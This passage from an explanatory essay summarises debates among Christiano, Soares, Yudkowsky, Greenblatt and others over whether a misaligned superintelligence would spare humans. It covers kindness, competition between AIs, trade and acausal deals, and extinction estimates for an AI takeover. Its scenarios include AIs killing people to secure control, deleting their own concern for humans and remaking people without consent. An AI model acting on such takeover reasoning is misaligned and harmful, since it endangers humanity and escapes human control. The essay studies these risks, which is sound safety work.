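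Christiano answers that being kind to others ordinarily includes paying attention to what they want. If someone tries to help a group of creatures and they strongly dislike the help, the normal response is to try something else. He imagines a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive and wondering whether the humans will kill them. He thinks it would be odd for one of them to predict that humans would care about them and yet transform their society in a way they considered as bad as murder. Attempts to respect others' preferences usually involve respecting their autonomy, and an AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human values to learn that people don't want to die.

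Soares replies that the creatures might not object. They might have inconsistent preferences, accept every step they were offered, and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He compares this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to whatever they believe at the time. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If people met a young alien civilization, he expects they would try to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of helping it get what it wanted.

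An AI that consulted people would not kill them in the name of helping them, since they would object at once. Consulting them would protect much less against gradual manipulation, or against wishes that they later regret. Christiano is mainly arguing about whether people would survive, and Soares about whether the future would be good, so both could be right about many cases. During the exchange, Soares said he had moved somewhat toward expecting an AI to keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

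One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests respect for the boundaries of other beings as a simpler form of concern. An AI with this motive wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming the ones it found. It would mostly leave people alone, so it would have less need to interpret their wishes. It might still have to help them if its factories were heating the oceans.

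### How likely the right concern is

The main evidence that minds can develop kindness is that humans did. Christiano finds it strange to be confident that AIs will have less than a millionth as much kindness as the only intelligent species anyone has observed. He rejects the objection that humans are picking out a quirk of their own and looking for it everywhere, because any species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, has reason to ask whether the AI will kill it.

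Yudkowsky believes that human kindness resulted from many accidents. For example, people needed to exchange favours, understood others by imagining being in their position, and lived near allies. Evolution also did not keep optimizing people after they became clever enough to calculate when kindness would benefit them. He thinks other evolved species might share some of this history, but AIs trained by current methods would not.

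Christiano thinks the list of influences supports his side. If ten separate influences each made humans a little kinder, another kind of mind could have ten of its own, and the sum of many influences tends to vary less than a single strong one. AIs learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for treating users well. He takes seriously one of Yudkowsky's points, that developers keep optimizing AIs after they become intelligent. This further training could remove kindness if kindness significantly hurt performance, but probably wouldn't if kindness made no difference.

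Averaging reduces the spread of outcomes only if the influences are fairly independent and add up in the same way in different minds, and AI training could change many of them at once. Even so, near-certainty in either direction is hard to justify from one observed case and a list of plausible causes. Christiano said he could see the chance that an AI cares a little falling to 50 percent, but not to 10 percent. Soares wasn't sure he would go above 90 percent on his own view.

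Yudkowsky and Soares are also pessimistic because a young AI's concern for humans might disappear when the AI reflects on its goals and modifies itself. That possibility makes the behaviour of today's models, reassuring or not, weaker evidence than it seems of how a superintelligence would treat humans.

### What human treatment of animals suggests

Christiano says people kill cows because it helps them achieve something, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Soares argues that cows survive mainly because people can't yet turn the same material into something more useful. If lab-grown meat became good and cheap, the number of cows might collapse, as the number of horses did after the invention of the car. Horses remain because some people like having them around. An AI might keep humans for the same reason, but only if it liked them more than whatever else it could make from the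 same atoms.

Critics of Christiano add that humanity spends far more on using animals than on protecting them, so a weak preference for kindness may be outweighed by a stronger harmful one. Human attitudes also vary widely: St Francis is said to have preached to animals, while other people have cared nothing for animals or for whole groups of humans. An AI could therefore inherit some human values and still not care about people outside whatever group it favoured.

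Humans' treatment of animals supports Christiano's claim that powerful beings can care a little about weak ones, but it gives little reason to expect the weak to do well when harming them is profitable. His argument depends only on the first point if an AI would gain almost nothing by killing people. Some models in HarvestBench drove over animals even when sparing them used no fuel, but they were obedient systems playing a game, so the result is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want for itself.

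Cows also show that survival can be a poor guide to welfare. Farmed animals are numerous because people use them, and many live badly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's argument worries that people who predict AIs will keep humans alive rarely mention outcomes worse than death.

### Replacing people with something better

An AI might lose its concern for existing people without becoming any less benevolent. Oliver Habryka, who also replied to Christiano, expects "kindness" to break down in a mind that reflects on it long enough and gains enough power. He suspects that after much reflection he would see no reason to favour the beings alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead. If an AI valued something human-like, it might prefer an idealized version to actual humans, much as an agent that maximized total welfare would give all its resources to Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries.

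A commenter on Greenblatt's notes roughly estimates that the matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort could instead perform about 10^39 computations a second. All the computers in the world today would need about three billion years to do what it could do in one second. The commenter sees no place for biological humans in a world run by an AI that wanted computation. The estimate assumes computers near the physical limit, and it measures how much the AI would give up in absolute terms. The size of that loss wouldn't settle whether an AI would spare humans if it followed a rule against killing or valued leaving them a fixed share of resources.

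Christiano calls this reasoning impartial, because it gives existing people no priority over possible ones, and he thinks most people don't reason that way. He doubts that humans would discard 99 percent of their kindness toward existing beings if they had time to reflect. Greenblatt agrees, and expects that most humans, and probably many aliens, would want to preserve anyone who objected to being replaced. Habryka responds that he isn't talking about impartiality. He thinks an AI could conclude that the concept of "existing weak agents" no longer fits the world, just as people who stop believing in gods reach that conclusion about gods without deciding to treat them harshly.

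Christiano observes that Habryka's argument is partly a prediction about human nature. If people would keep their concern for existing beings after long reflection, the argument is much weaker, though an AI's ideas could still develop differently.

### Competition and forgotten chores

If many AIs compete, those that spend resources on humans might lose ground to those that don't. How quickly this happens depends on how much the spending slows their growth. Suppose each generation of AIs builds the next, and one line grows a millionth less per generation because it spares people. That line would take about 690,000 generations to fall to half the size of an equally capable rival. If sparing people reduced growth by a tenth, it would take only seven.

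Christiano estimates the handicap at well below a millionth, at least in the long run. Greenblatt also argues that an AI with a small concern for humans can still care mainly about long-term power, and do whatever it takes to keep up until the competition is over. But he thinks an all-out race could make it much harder to spare people. If rivals were heating the planet and no one could stop them, a kind AI might have to build enormous shelters when it most needed its resources to compete. AIs might avoid this by agreeing not to race, and Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that they would agree before conditions became deadly.

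An AI could lose its concern for humans even if that concern is only a small handicap, because it might deliberately remove every motive that could distract it from winning. The concern can also disappear by accident over many generations if nothing maintains it. Both possibilities make early coordination more important, because any concern the first powerful AIs had for humans would need to last until they could make binding agreements.

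An AI might also care slightly about humans but never get round to acting on it. Greenblatt points out that people and organizations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even ones that require few resources. This resembles the planner that never checks the village's wells, although Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence would probably do better. Another commenter argues that allowing for humans would complicate every plan and design, so the extra computation might be worth more to the AI than the sunlight.

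### Reasons to spare people without caring about them

An AI with no concern for humans might still keep them alive if it gained something by doing so. The simplest proposal is that people could work for it. By the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, one needs 26 hours of labour and the other 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively better at and trades the surplus, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

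However, the principle of comparative advantage shows only that both sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that one side might do even better by killing the other and taking its property. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the principle doesn't guarantee wages high enough to live on. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their feed. If the land and sunlight that support a person would produce more for the AI in some other use, the AI gains nothing by trading with that person.

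People often put this more bluntly by saying that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes the usual explanation, that ants have nothing to offer that humans couldn't take. Ants also can't negotiate, whereas people could at least discuss terms with an AI. That removes one obstacle to a deal, but the AI could still choose to do without people.

Humans have more to offer an AI before a takeover than after one. The risk-averse AIs that Forethought proposes might cooperate for as little as 10 cents a day as long as a rebellion could still fail. Payment stops working once the AIs no longer need to fear failure. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* likewise warns that satisfying such preferences doesn't remove the danger once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

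Other proposals depend on distant parties who care about humans. An AI might meet aliens willing to pay for living people or for stored copies of their brains. Some decision theorists think that agents can cooperate without contact, which they call acausal trade, if each can predict how the other reasons. Christiano gives the example of a civilization that keeps control of its AI and then simulates other AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over. The civilization could reward the simulated AIs that treat their creators kindly. A real AI, unable to tell whether it was in such a simulation, might spare people in case it was.

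Soares objects that somebody has to give the AI something it wants in exchange, and that the possible benefactors have many other uses for their resources. He finds it more plausible to hope for friendly aliens than to expect clever decision theory to make an uncaring AI cooperate. Even then, he says, most people would consider what would probably happen to them death, since the AI might destroy their bodies and sell copies of them a billion years later.

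The buyers might not want what humans want, either. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggests that some would pay more for a frozen, untouched copy of humanity than for people living freely. Habryka thinks the case from trade is stronger than the case from kindness, but notes that it depends on humans having had some chance of solving alignment, because otherwise they would have had nothing to bargain with.

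In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AIs took such trade seriously and nobody offered more for another outcome. If those chances were independent and the conditions held, the chance of at least one sufficient motive would be 84 percent, but he accepts that the two are correlated, which lowers the figure. Most of his optimism about motives therefore depends on trade, which is the hardest part of the argument to test.

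### The danger during a takeover

An AI that could easily spare people once it was in control might still kill them to gain control. People could fight back or sabotage its equipment, and Soares points out that they could also build a second superintelligence. The AI might judge that killing them was easier than guarding against all of this. Carl Shulman, who largely agrees with Christiano, replies that an established AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human for a negligible share of its resources. That would work once the AI was secure, but a weaker AI still fighting for control might not have those guards.

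Christiano thinks conflict is the most likely reason people would die. A few days' delay can decide a war between AIs, even though it hardly matters to a civilization that will last billions of years. His main argument is that sparing humans would take only a billionth or trillionth of an AI's resources, but that estimate doesn't apply to an AI that might lose everything by slowing down.

Greenblatt estimates the separate risks as follows, assuming that misaligned AIs take over. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them drastically without their consent, or uploads them in a way they wouldn't accept on reflection.

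| Cause | Chance of human extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in extinction |
| An active wish to kill or remake people | 4% | An 8% chance that many die, including in extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average, including in extinction |

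He describes these as low-effort guesses on a very speculative topic. In later comments, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25 percent to 35 percent.

Several commenters think Greenblatt underestimates the danger of the takeover. One argues that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have strong reason to release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people. Greenblatt replies that human coups usually kill few people, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response while an AI was still quietly gaining power. The comparison with coups is limited, because coup leaders usually want a population to rule and an AI might not.

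Another reply to Greenblatt predicts that either almost everyone would survive or almost everyone would die. It draws an analogy to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are just violent enough to kill half the passengers. Similarly, people who saw the oceans heating up would resist, and the AI would then either lose or remove the threat completely. The writer gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people and an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers extinction and outcomes where a few people survive in something like a zoo. These figures include futures where AIs don't take over. If they do, the writer expects about 89 percent of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50 percent.
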